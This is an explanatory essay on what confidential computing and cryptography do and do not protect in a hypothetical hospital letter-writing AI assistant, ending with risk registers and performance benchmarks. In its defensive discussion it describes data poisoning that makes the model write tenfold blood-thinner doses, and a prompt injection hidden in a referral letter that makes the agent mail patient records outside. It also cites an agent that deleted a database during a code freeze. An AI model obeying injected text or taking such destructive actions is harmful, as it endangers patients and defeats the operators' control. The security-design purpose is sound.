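# Designing generative AI systems for the risks that cryptography and confidential computing do not cover

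## What cryptography and confidential computing guarantee

Cryptography and confidential computing are two families of methods for keeping data secret from whoever runs the computer that processes them. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk and in transit over a network, but normally not during processing. A language model works by multiplying the numbers of a prompt with its weights (the values it learned in training), and the processor normally needs both unencrypted. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes confidential computing as the layer that protects data during processing. The computation runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read or change. Remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement, lets a remote party check which software the TEE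 has loaded before sending it anything. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial inference service of this kind. Several cryptographic techniques have related aims but rely on mathematics instead of a chip.

### The hospital assistant and its parties

Suppose a company offers hospitals an assistant that writes discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what the hospital did and which drugs the patient should now take. The assistant reads the patient's record, retrieves medical guidelines from a document store, drafts the letter and sends it with a mail tool. It uses an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. The company fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on sample letters, which produced an adapter, a small file of weights that the company adds to the original model's. In LoRA, a common kind of adapter, each adapted weight matrix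 W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices that hold everything the fine-tuning changed. The model runs on GPUs that the company rents from a cloud operator.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes three parties to such a service, each of which assumes the other two might steal from it. The hospital owns the data and wants to keep prompts and replies secret. The company counts as the model owner because it adapted the model, and it wants to keep its adapter secret. The infrastructure operator runs the machines, the network and the hypervisor (the software that hosts virtual machines), and wants to be able to assure the hospital and the company that it cannot see their secrets.

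A claim that data is secret therefore has to specify from whom. *Confidential Prompting* (2024) points out that running a model service inside a protected virtual machine hides the prompts from the cloud provider but not from the model's provider, whose program receives them in plain text. The hospital can avoid taking the company's word only if it can inspect the program and confirm that the code neither logs nor copies patient records, and that this code is what runs. Otherwise, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, the hospital must trust the company explicitly.

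### One prompt, from start-up to reply

Server processors with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP can put a whole virtual machine into a TEE, making it a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory under keys that the hypervisor cannot read. Prompts and weights also pass through the GPU, so they need protection there too. In NVIDIA's design, as described in ACM Queue, the GPU measures its own firmware as it boots, opens a secure session with the driver inside the confidential virtual machine, and signs a report of the measurements. Intel recommends attesting the CPU and GPU together, because the GPU's TEE depends on the CPU's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the data that flow between them.

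Most of the steps happen before any doctor asks for a letter. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider (here the company) builds and signs an image of the virtual machine and encrypts the model files. It gives a key management service the decryption key and a policy for releasing it. After the operator launches the image, a verifier sends a nonce, a random number used once. Software inside the virtual machine collects evidence from the CPU and GPU and binds it to the nonce, so that nobody can replay old evidence. The verifier then compares the evidence with reference values for the firmware, the image and the state of the GPU.

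If everything matches, the key service releases the model key. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the attestation includes a public key from the TEE. The key service encrypts the model key with that public key, so only that TEE can decrypt it. The TEE then decrypts the model files only inside protected memory.

Now a doctor asks for a letter. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design with a prototype on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, sets out what happens next. The machine that runs the model has generated a key pair at start-up and kept the private half inside its TEE. The public half goes to the hospital's client together with an attestation. An attestation alone would leave a hole here, since someone in the middle could forward the genuine document with a public key of his own, and the client would encrypt the patient's record for the interceptor. So the machine supplies its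 public key when it requests the attestation, and the verifier writes

SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key)

into the report before signing it. (SHA-512 is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint; ‖ joins two strings end to end.)

The client first verifies the signature on the report. It then compares the report's claims with its own policy, which covers the expected measurements, the debugging switches and the GPU's secure boot, among other things. Finally, it recomputes the hash from the key it received, a check that a swapped key would fail. If any check fails, the record stays in the hospital.

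The client and the machine can agree on a key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The client holds a secret number a, the machine holds a secret number b, and both know a point G on an elliptic curve. The client sends aG and the machine sends bG. Each can then compute abG, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly do, and both use it to derive the key that encrypts the prompt. A gateway that forwards the ciphertext can read which machine to send it to, but cannot read the prompt.

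Inside the confidential virtual machine, the CPU decrypts the prompt, re-encrypts it for the GPU and sends it across. The GPU runs the model and returns the result by the same protected route. Sources differ on how the data are protected while in the GPU. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a memory region behind hardware firewalls, whereas *OpenPcc* describes the memory itself as encrypted. A designer whose argument depends on this difference should check how the exact GPU in use protects its memory. The virtual machine encrypts the draft letter with the shared key. Before sending the reply, it wipes the prompt and the KV cache, a store of intermediate values from which researchers have reconstructed prompts.

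The trust boundary separates the components a party relies on from everything it assumes an attacker may control. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, any component with access to plaintext weights, prompts, replies, intermediate values or request metadata belongs inside the boundary. The operator stays outside, but it still decides whether the machine starts and can switch it off at any time, so the guarantee of secrecy does not extend to availability.

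### What a measurement covers

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software and configuration, so changing one byte of either produces a different hash. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of remote attestation, describes how measurements build up in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can then measure an application. In the RFC's terms, the "attester" produces the evidence, the "verifier" appraises it, and the "relying party" decides what to do with the outcome. In the hospital case, the confidential virtual machine is the attester. The company's key service is a relying party at start-up, and the hospital's client is another when a doctor sends a prompt.

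Anything loaded after the measured layers is not measured unless somebody hashes it separately. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program in the TEE be a generic loader that can serve many models. Attestation then identifies the loader but not the weights it fetched. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) fills this gap by hashing the weights, including the adapter, once at start-up and signing the hash with a key held inside the TEE. Later signatures tie the model to its inputs and output. The start-up hash cannot cover a guideline that the assistant retrieves later, because nobody knew its content when the machine started.

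Coverage also depends on what the client compares. In the security analysis in *OpenPcc*, the measurements cover firmware, kernel and application code, but the CPU measurement listed among the client's checks in the implementation is the digest of the virtual firmware. A client that compared no other measurement would accept a changed application on unchanged firmware, unless the firmware refused to load it. The implementation's client also accepts a platform whose security status is "OutOfDate", which may be sensible for a prototype. The hardware reports the status, but whether to accept it is a policy choice. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) makes the same distinction, with attestation binding the channel to an execution identity while the application defines which software and models it approves.

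Another limit is that attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up, according to NVIDIA. If an attacker exploits a bug in the model server an hour later, the start-up measurement does not change.

### What four cryptographic techniques promise, and to whom

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. A hospital encrypts a record x, a company's server computes on the ciphertext, and only the hospital can decrypt the result: Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x). The server learns nothing about x, and the hospital need not trust a chip maker for this. The basic technique does not show that the server computed the function f the hospital intended. If the server ran a different model on the same ciphertext, the result would still decrypt normally. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the technique was not yet mature enough for AI inference.

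Secure multi-party computation lets parties compute an agreed result from their private inputs while learning only that result and whatever follows from it about each other's inputs. A simple version splits a secret number x into two shares, a random r and x − r, and gives one to each of two servers. Neither share alone reveals anything about x. The servers can add shared numbers locally and multiply them by exchanging masked messages, and at the end they combine their shares of the result. The guarantee holds as long as no more than a stated number of parties pool what they have, so it offers little protection if one company owns both servers. Some protocols also protect the result against a party that departs from the rules, while others assume that everyone follows them.

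A zero-knowledge proof assures a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the prover's secrets behind it. For example, a language model provider can prove that the weights it committed to last month produced a particular reply to a particular prompt, and the customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. The provider still sees the prompt. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), full proofs of inference cover a version of the model in integer or fixed-point arithmetic, whereas production systems use floating-point numbers. The two versions can produce different replies on long texts or when two next words are almost equally likely, and an honest provider then cannot produce a proof for the reply it gave.

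Differential privacy protects the people whose records went into something that others will see, such as a statistic or a trained model. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

with small ε and δ. If the company fine-tuned on real patients' letters under this rule, nobody who studies the adapter could learn much that depends on whether one particular patient was among them. A patient whose record arrives in today's prompt gets nothing from that promise. Designers can apply the idea at other points of release. *SpliTEE* (2026) couples it with a TEE for a setting in which the provider can watch everything the GPU receives and computes.

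### A poisoned model that passes every check

Suppose someone slips forged letters into the company's fine-tuning data, so that the model learns to write ten times the right dose of a blood thinner whenever the record mentions kidney disease. This is an example of poisoning, which means planting data that change what a model learns or what a retrieval system returns. The company doesn't notice, so it hashes the finished adapter, enters the hash as the reference value, encrypts the file and uploads it.

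Every later step works as designed. The measurement matches because the company took the reference value from the poisoned file, and the key service releases the key. The hospital's client confirms that the signature, claims and key are correct. The CPU and GPU perform every multiplication correctly, and the letter containing the tenfold dose travels back encrypted. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, states that such a model "will attest correctly and execute faithfully inside a TEE".

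Replacing the TEE with cryptography would not help. Under homomorphic encryption the hospital would decrypt the same dose, and a zero-knowledge proof would correctly show that the committed weights had produced it. Differential privacy in training is a partial exception. If δ = 0 and each forged letter counts as one person's data, k forged letters can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(kε). This bound grows exponentially with k, so it meaningfully limits the effect of three letters but hardly limits that of three thousand.

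### Four claims that people merge

Much confusion about these systems comes from failing to distinguish four claims, each of which can be true while another is false: that the data stayed secret, that the expected program ran, that the program is good, and that the result is right.

Secrecy and program identity are separate guarantees. Attestation can correctly confirm that a TEE is running the company's approved code even if that code leaks records by writing prompts to a log outside the TEE. A server working under homomorphic encryption can run the wrong model on a record while keeping the record secret.

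The poisoned adapter shows that a system in an expected state is not necessarily in a good one. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this in the standard, where they write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'". One of their examples is a healthcare system that refuses to send records to a machine not known to be in a good state. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines attestation more loosely, as technical assurance about properties such as a model's performance, fairness and robustness. This definition appears on the same page that introduces hardware TEEs, so a reader could easily conclude that an attested model is a fair one. If a fairness test runs inside a TEE and the score is signed, the signature shows that this test ran on this model, but people must still judge whether the test measures fairness.

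Any model sometimes gives a wrong result, even when the program is good, and a bad program can give right results for months. The poisoned adapter writes flawless letters for every patient without kidney disease, so a spot check of fifty letters might well find no errors.

TEEs and the techniques above address secrecy and program identity, each under its own assumptions. Hardware flaws, for example, can break the assumptions behind a TEE. A designer needs a different kind of evidence to show that a program is good or correct. *OpenPcc* therefore puts prompt injection and data poisoning outside its scope.

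### Three classes of remaining risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a stated control has worked as designed. For an assistant with intact encryption and valid attestation, this risk falls into three classes, according to where the harm occurs.

Data supply chain risk comes from the material a system is built from or reads. The supply chain includes all data, models, adapters and retrieved documents, along with the parties that handle them. A poisoned adapter is one example, and a tampered guideline is another. If someone with write access to the document store changes "5 mg" to "50 mg", the assistant retrieves the page and follows it, even if the model itself is sound.

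A retrieved page can also contain a prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that an attacker wrote so that the model follows it as an instruction. For instance, a line in a referral letter could tell the assistant to send a copy of the record to an outside address. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Forough and colleagues observe that the attacker does not need to break any login, and that signing a document does not remove a malicious sentence from it. They cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single email could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. The text arrives through the supply chain, but the damage may appear only in what the system writes or does.

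Output risk lies in the text the system produces, such as a wrong dose in a letter. This error can occur without an attacker. The model may hallucinate, which means it writes fluent text that neither its input nor the facts support. For example, when the record lists no dose for a drug, the model may supply a plausible one. The family doctor reads a tidy letter on hospital paper and has no reason to doubt the dose.

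Behaviour risk comes from the actions an assistant takes. For example, it may draft a correct letter but email it to the wrong person, perhaps because an injected instruction changed the recipient, or perhaps because two patients are called Maria Schmidt. Encrypting the mail connection protects the letter in transit but does not stop it from reaching the wrong person. Forough and colleagues stress that once data leave the attested boundary, the TEE no longer controls them, and protection depends on access control, sandboxing and the application's own policy. Attestation can also show that the genuine mail tool handled the request, but that tool sends the letter to whatever address it receives.

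## Deciding which control covers which risk

Encryption and attestation do not cover the risks in the hospital assistant's data supply chain, letters and actions. Each risk needs people to choose a control and keep it working. In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Bellemans, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue that designers of generative AI get little help with the choice. Researchers keep refining lists of threats and countermeasures, but few have worked out which countermeasure suits which threat. The paper is about privacy, but designers face the same gap when dealing with poisoned data or misdirected letters.

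### Six steps from a drawing to a decision

A designer starts by drawing every path that data take. In the hospital example, the patient's record goes from the hospital's client into the confidential virtual machine. Guidelines come from the document store, and the adapter comes from the company's build server. The draft goes back to the doctor, and the finished letter leaves through the mail tool. The drawing also includes logs, crash reports and attestation evidence, because they cross the trust boundary too.

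The second step is to name the parties and write down what each may see. The list should cover the secrets that the hospital and the company want to keep, as well as side information, such as the size and timing of messages, which the cloud operator can see. The third step is to list the adversaries, including people with valid logins.

In the fourth step, the designer writes each risk as a sentence with an actor, a path and a harm. Instead of "prompt injection", for example, the designer would write "An outsider hides an instruction in a referral letter, the assistant follows it, and a patient's record goes to the outsider." Bellemans and colleagues show why the detail matters, using the example of a chatbot that answers employees' questions about holidays and other personnel matters. The chatbot might reveal a stored fact about an employee, or it might invent one. Both count as disclosure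 of personal data, but access control helps only with the stored fact, because an invented fact has no record that anyone could lock, correct or delete.

The fifth step is to ask which property of the system would prevent the harm. Security engineers traditionally choose among confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) divides integrity into narrower properties for systems that generate text. Output integrity failed in *Mata v. Avianca*, where lawyers in a US court cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Provenance integrity concerns the recorded lineage from training data to output, and semantic integrity means that the model keeps behaving as its developers intended. Without these distinctions, a designer might enter "integrity" against the risk of a wrong dose and choose encryption, which protects the output from alteration but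 doesn't make the dose correct.

Finally, the designer assigns a control and an owner and writes down the residual risk.

### Four adversaries and nine goals

A designer can start with the four classes of adversary defined in the survey by Forough and colleagues. An external attacker controls no privileged software but can write text that the agent will read. A compromised co-tenant runs another workload on the same hardware and can watch how its neighbour uses caches and memory. A malicious infrastructure operator controls the hypervisor, the management software and the physical configuration. A compromised agent belongs to a group of cooperating agents and can feed the others false context or forged messages.

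Confidential computing is designed mainly to protect against the operator. Forough and colleagues say it also offers meaningful protection against the co-tenant and provides trust boundaries that help against a compromised agent. They do not claim that it stops the external attacker's text from steering the model. Their four classes leave out the company employee who has the right to approve an adapter, the pharmacist who has the right to edit a guideline, and harms that nobody intends, so a designer has to add these.

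The analysis rests on four assumptions, each of which can fail: the TEE hardware works as specified, the measured code is the code the relying party means to trust, standard cryptography holds, and the verifier checks the evidence properly before releasing secrets.

The survey divides an agent into five layers. In the hospital's case, perception takes in records and guidelines, and planning is where the model decides what to write and which tool to call. Memory holds the KV cache and any stored history, action is the use of the mail tool, and coordination covers messages between agents or with tool servers. Forough and colleagues then rate seven representative systems against nine security goals. Counting their marks gives these totals:

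| Layer | Goal | Meaning | Direct | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Input confidentiality | Prompts, retrieved documents and tool inputs stay secret | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Planning | Model confidentiality | Weights and system prompts stay secret | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Planning | Execution integrity | The intended code runs in the intended state | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Memory | Memory confidentiality | KV cache, history and document indexes stay secret | 1 | 4 | 2 |
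| Action | Tool-call integrity | The operator cannot alter a tool call, and a policy governs its release | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Coordination | Message authenticity | A message comes from its claimed sender | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Coordination | Provenance | The origin of a message or result is on record | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Coordination | Freshness | Evidence and results are current, not replayed | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| All | Side-channel resistance | Timing, caches and similar signals reveal nothing | 0 | 3 | 4 |

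Only 15 of the 63 marks indicate direct coverage, and none of those is for freshness or side-channel resistance. Omega, an agent runtime built on AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, comes closest to full coverage. It covers five goals directly and four partly, and it checks a written policy before each tool call.

A second table classifies the seven systems by type. Three protect a single exchange with a model, so Forough and colleagues consider their results only partly transferable to agents. Two deal with agents that use tools, and two with groups of agents. The two tables sometimes disagree. BlockA2A, which records agents' actions on a blockchain, has a mark for direct coverage of provenance in one and "partial provenance support" in the other. A designer who relies on a single mark should therefore read the paper behind it.

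The coding rules also limit what can be concluded from the marks. Forough and colleagues count a goal as covered only if a paper provides a mechanism that directly addresses it against the relevant adversary. This rule is cautious, but the marks still record only what a design contains, not whether it survived an attack. They also left out defences made purely of software or purely of cryptography, so a designer may still have a defence for a goal marked "none".

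A designer also cannot combine the best-rated protections from several systems. CAEC, the only system that directly covers memory confidentiality, lets programs share protected memory on Arm's newer processors. Omega relies on AMD SEV-SNP, which gives each virtual machine its own encryption key and could not support this sharing without hardware changes, so Omega cannot simply adopt CAEC's approach.

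Even a system with nine direct marks could send a patient's record to an attacker. Tool-call integrity stops the operator from changing the recipient after the model has chosen one, but it does not stop a hidden instruction from influencing the choice. Omega's policy check might block the letter, but only if someone had written a rule about recipients.

### What the industry claims for confidential computing

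Several industry documents also appear to promise protection against poisoning and manipulation. An Intel white paper lists data poisoning among the threats to AI, including poisoning through third-party sources and malicious insiders. The defense it proposes is confidential computing, which it says enables "models to be trained only on verifiably unmodified inputs".

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, makes a similar claim about agents. Its *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, submitted to the US standards institute, credits TEEs with "preventing the poisoning of the tools and configuration". Agents often reach their tools through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, and an attacker can poison such a tool by hiding instructions in its description. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (Bursell, 2025)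 presents attestation as a way to track provenance and protect systems from training to inference. Martinez writes in *Agentic AI Security is moving fast. Here's where to start* that extending protection to the GPU "closes the last major gap in the end-to-end trust architecture".

Two versions of the poisoned adapter test these claims. In the first, an administrator at the cloud operator tries to swap training letters in memory during fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning runs in a TEE and the company has signed the training files, the swap fails or is detected, so Intel's claim holds here.

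In the other version, a supplier sells the company a batch of letters that includes a few forgeries, and the company's data team signs for the delivery. The forged letters are also "verifiably unmodified", because nobody has changed them since they arrived. So the claim fails for third-party sources, even though Intel names them as a route for poisoning, and for an insider whose job is to approve data. Both failures are examples of the limit that Forough and colleagues describe for poisoned models.

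The claim about poisoned tools is also only partly true. If the agent requires a measurement, a fake tool server cannot produce the right one. Forough and colleagues report that in Omega's evaluation, attackers could trivially impersonate MCP servers that lacked attestation. But if a developer writes a malicious description into a tool before its release, the tool's measurement is still valid. The Confidential Computing Consortium itself warns in the same submission that MCP servers may install unsigned packages each time they start, which creates a supply-chain risk even inside a TEE.

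The consortium largely accepts these limits in its detailed discussion. In a response to the British government, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) names data poisoning, supply-chain compromise and agent manipulation in its summary and then recommends confidential computing as a foundational layer. It later concedes that "runtime isolation does not address logical poisoning" and recommends scanning text before it enters an agent's memory. The consortium's *Securing the Agentic Future* lists memory poisoning as a key risk, but none of the five measures under its next heading, "Why Confidential Computing Is the Answer", examines what an agent stores. The technical dispute is therefore smaller than the headings suggest, but a buyer who reads only the headings may leave a risk uncovered.

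The industry argues, with good reason, for using TEEs more widely because they can protect the other controls. An operator with access to the hypervisor can bypass a filter that runs as ordinary software. Intel describes an attested module that restricts queries to a model to stop attackers from reconstructing its training data. The TEE keeps the operator from switching the module off unnoticed. The company could run a scanner for forged letters in the same way, but the TEE would not make the scanner better at detecting forgeries.

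### Dividing the responsibility

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns duties to seven parties. In the hospital example they might correspond to the following:

| NVIDIA's party | In the example | Others rely on it for | It must not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company | Defining the approved workload | Access to the hospital's infrastructure, data stores or logs |
| Enterprise data owner | The hospital | Deciding which data may enter and what the service may log | Unencrypted weights or model keys |
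| Platform operator | The cloud operator | Availability and correct launching | Weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Confidential computing software provider | Supplier of attestation tools | Correct measurements, patches and enforcement of key release | Model keys, unless it runs the key service |
| Application developer | The company | Application behaviour, authorisation and logging | Unencrypted weights or model keys |
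| Key-release authority | The company or an outside service | Enforcing and auditing the policy | Administration of the machines |
| End user | The doctor | Authorised inputs | Model internals or administrative control |

The company has at least two roles. NVIDIA wants the application developer to have no access to the weights, but here the developer also made the adapter. If it also runs the key service, it approves its own work. The hospital could ask for an outside key service, or at least for different people in each role.

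NVIDIA also assigns "business risk acceptance" to the data owner, so the hospital accepts the risk of a poisoned adapter without being allowed to inspect the weights. For cases where code handles customers' data, NVIDIA mentions source review, outside audits and reproducible builds, which let others check that the published source produces the same program. These all examine code, so the hospital would also need evidence about the adapter, such as test results and a record of the training data.

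NVIDIA lists several dangers that confidential computing does not address, including a malicious image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code, an application that logs patient data, and a compromised key-release administrator. Each involves a party in the table that the system relies on for something. The table does not explicitly make any party responsible for the truth of a letter or the content of a guideline.

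Ownership also depends on the platform. In NVIDIA's version for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, the platform operator becomes responsible for keeping sensitive content out of the platform's logs. A company that moves its service to Kubernetes must therefore revise its list of owners.

### Justifying the choice

Once a risk is stated exactly, several controls may seem to fit. Bellemans and colleagues recommend discarding those that the deployer cannot apply before ranking the rest. Which controls remain depends on whether the deployer controls the training data, the weights or only the prompts. For example, a company that rents a finished model through an interface cannot train it with differential privacy. The company in the hospital example can train its adapter that way, but not the open-weight model underneath, which somebody else trained.

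If the risk is that the model invents a dose, the designer can justify choosing a program that compares each dose in the draft with the patient's record, because this is feasible and acts on the cause. Further fine-tuning is also feasible and may make the error rarer, but it cannot rule it out. Removing unnecessary data from the prompt is often a good first measure for privacy, but it doesn't help here because the invented dose was never in the prompt. A TEE doesn't help either. The designer should note that the program cannot judge a dose for which the record has no entry. Bellemans and colleagues want such gaps stated openly.

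They also warn against treating each risk in isolation. They cite an earlier study of a robotaxi service in which three published methods for selecting privacy technologies all proved inadequate. Each method picked at least one technology per threat, but a new technology can create new threats. For the hospital, choosing a TEE to guard against the operator adds the risk that misuse goes unseen. Many monitoring tools inspect a program's memory, which a TEE prevents, as the Confidential Computing Consortium acknowledges.

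These recommendations come from a position paper that leaves the full mapping from threats to controls, and its validation, to future work. For now, a designer's written reasons are the main thing a reviewer can check.

### A risk register for the hospital assistant

A risk register records the outcome of the six steps. For the hospital assistant it could look like this:

| Risk | Property needed | Control | Owner | Residual risk |
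|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud administrator copies the machine's memory and reads patient records | Secrecy from the operator | Attested TEE on CPU and GPU | Company's platform lead | Side channels; message sizes and times |
| A thief copies the adapter from the operator's disk and sells it | Secrecy of the model | Encryption and key release after attestation | Head of the key service | A key administrator changes the policy |
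| A company developer leaves debug logging on, and support staff read records | Secrecy from the company | Code review; the hospital accepts only reviewed builds | Hospital's security officer | A leak that reviewers do not recognise |
| A data supplier delivers forged letters, and the model learns a tenfold dose | Sound training data | Checks on sources and tests of the adapter | Company's data lead | A trigger that no test contains |
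| A staff member with editing rights changes a dose in a guideline, and the assistant repeats it | Sound retrieved documents | Approval by a second person | Hospital's chief pharmacist | An error that both people accept |
| An outsider hides an instruction in a referral letter, and the assistant mails a record to the outsider | Limited authority to act | List of permitted recipients outside the model | Company's mail tool lead | Misuse of a permitted address |
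| Without any attacker, the model invents a dose and the family doctor prescribes it | Correct output | Comparison with the record; doctor's approval | Hospital's medical director | A dose that is already wrong in the record |
| Without any attacker, the assistant confuses two patients called Maria Schmidt and mails a letter to the wrong practice | Correct recipient | Address taken from the patient number | Hospital's records manager | An outdated address on file |
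| An employee with a valid login produces false letters to obtain drugs | Detectable misuse | Safety signal from inside the TEE | Hospital's security officer | Misuse that resembles ordinary work |
| Under heavy load the service silently skips the guidelines, and a letter omits a warning | Visible failure | No draft without retrieval | Company's service manager | Late letters |

Confidential computing is the main control in only the first two rows. It also helps against the logging error once someone has reviewed the build. The row on heavy load is based on a warning in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that an overloaded generative system may switch to a smaller model or drop retrieval instead of failing visibly.

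Similar harms can need different controls. The hidden instruction and the confusion between patients both cause a letter to go to the wrong address. A list of permitted recipients blocks the letter to an outsider, but the other Maria Schmidt's family doctor is probably on the list. One control may also cover several risks. Comparing doses with the record would also catch the poisoned adapter's tenfold dose if the record contains the correct dose. It would miss a dose that the assistant took from an altered guideline if the drug is not yet in the record.

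### Two errors a reviewer can catch

A common error is choosing a control that protects against the wrong adversary. In a 2026 event report, the Confidential Computing Consortium describes an agent in a live system that deleted a commercial database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The consortium then argues that a hardware boundary must underlie everything else. But by its own account, no outsider or cloud administrator interfered, so running the agent in a TEE would not have prevented the deletion.

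A reviewer can find this error by taking the actor from the risk sentence, following the path and checking where the control would block something. In the hidden instruction example, the attested machine accepts the referral letter, the model reads it and the mail tool sends the record. If the register named only a TEE as the control, nothing would block any of these steps. A login check would not block them either. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which concerns agents on supercomputers, explains that authentication and authorisation both succeed when a hijacked agent uses its own valid credentials.

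A familiar word can hide a mismatch between a control and a risk. *Attestation is All You Need* proposes "behavioral attestation", a continuous check that an agent's actions stay within its authorised limits. Hardware attestation checks software, so a reviewer who finds "attestation" in a register should ask what it attests. *AEX* (2026), which describes a scheme for signing the link between a request to a language model and the reply, makes this easier to answer by listing what the scheme does not prove. For example, it does not prove that the answer is true, that no hidden prompt influenced it, or that a particular set of weights produced it. Hospitals could ask every supplier for a similar list.

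The other error is a risk without an owner. An entry such as "shared responsibility" or "vendor" in the owner column is a warning sign, but a person's name can also mislead. If the company believes the hospital maintains the guidelines, and the hospital believes they came with the product, the company might list the hospital's chief pharmacist as the owner without asking, or the hospital might list the company's data lead. A reviewer can call the person named and ask what they would change tomorrow if the control failed. Anyone who has never heard of the risk, or who lacks permission to edit the document store, does not own the risk.

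## Choosing and placing the protected components

In the hospital's risk register, an attested TEE is the main control against a cloud administrator who copies patient records and a thief who steals the adapter. Homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs could provide some of this protection without relying on a chip maker. The register omits them mainly because of their computational overhead. They also differ in what they hide and from whom, and none of the cryptographic systems measured below hides both the record and the adapter from the cloud operator.

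### The price of a TEE

A GPU in confidential mode multiplies matrices about as fast as usual, but it takes longer to receive work from the CPU. Each time the CPU hands it a task (a "kernel launch"), the task crosses an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the delay on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. A launch took 3.45 microseconds without confidential mode and 15.7 microseconds with it.

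A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token can need hundreds of launches. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates this with about 181 launches per step. A step took 2,644 microseconds without protection and 6,358 with it, or 2.41 times as long. When they recorded all the launches as a CUDA graph, which the CPU submits as a single task, the protected step took 1.04 times as long as the unprotected one.

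Real services behave the same way. On one GPU, an unmodified version of SGLang, a program for serving language models, lost 35 to 39% of its throughput. With full CUDA graphs and some patches, the loss fell below 1%. For MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters (weights), the loss was about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, because GPUs that share a model must also encrypt what they send each other. These tests consisted mostly of generating text, and at a context of 32,000 tokens the loss was indistinguishable from measurement noise. The loss for training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13%, which matters if the company also wants to fine-tune inside a TEE. Both authors work at Confidential.ai. They did not measure start-up or attestation.

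In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré found that attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each chat on an NVIDIA H100 with AMD SEV-SNP. After that, with 256-token prompts and 48-token replies, confidential mode reduced throughput by 22% for a 3-billion-parameter model but only 0.3% for a 32-billion-parameter one. A larger model keeps the GPU busy for longer after each launch, so the fixed delay per launch is a smaller share of the total time.

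Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, seem to find the opposite. The time until the first token appeared rose by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and by 27.8% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. This may be because the Qwen model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it gives the GPU little more work than a small model would. Wang and colleagues did not profile the hardware, so their data cannot confirm this. They also do not report prompt or reply lengths, and they ran their tests with Secure Boot off, which a hospital should not accept.

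Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference by the protected throughput. Planners need the loss relative to unprotected throughput, which is 15.0% and 17.5%. Their test under rising load is more useful for planning capacity. The protected Qwen model stopped gaining throughput at 32 simultaneous requests, while the unprotected one improved until about 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 without. A company that tested its assistant only under light load would miss this. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity on a similar machine and then testing with real traffic.

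Leaving out the GPU is much slower. Dong and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment*, ran a DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters on CPUs under Intel TDX and got 3.44 tokens a second. A letter of 500 tokens would take almost two and a half minutes at that rate. This might do for a single ward that sends its letters overnight. (They do not state a sequence length either.)

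### The price of cryptography

Homomorphic encryption works fairly well for the large matrix multiplications in a language model but poorly for the functions between them, such as softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to one. Multi-party computation works well for those functions, but using it for the matrix multiplications would require the parties to exchange huge amounts of data. Systems that generate text therefore tend to combine the two techniques.

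*Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) presents CryptoGen. The hospital's client encrypts the prompt, and the company's server multiplies the encrypted numbers by its weights. Before a function such as softmax, the server subtracts a random mask from the ciphertext and sends the result to the client, which decrypts it. Each side now holds one share of the value. They compute the function jointly, and the client encrypts its share of the result and sends it back.

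Every multiplication also adds noise to a ciphertext, and too much noise makes it impossible to decrypt. When the noise in the stored KV cache nears that limit, the server masks the cache and sends it to the client to decrypt and re-encrypt. CryptoGen is faster than BOLT, an earlier system that reprocesses the whole text for every new token, because it keeps this encrypted cache.

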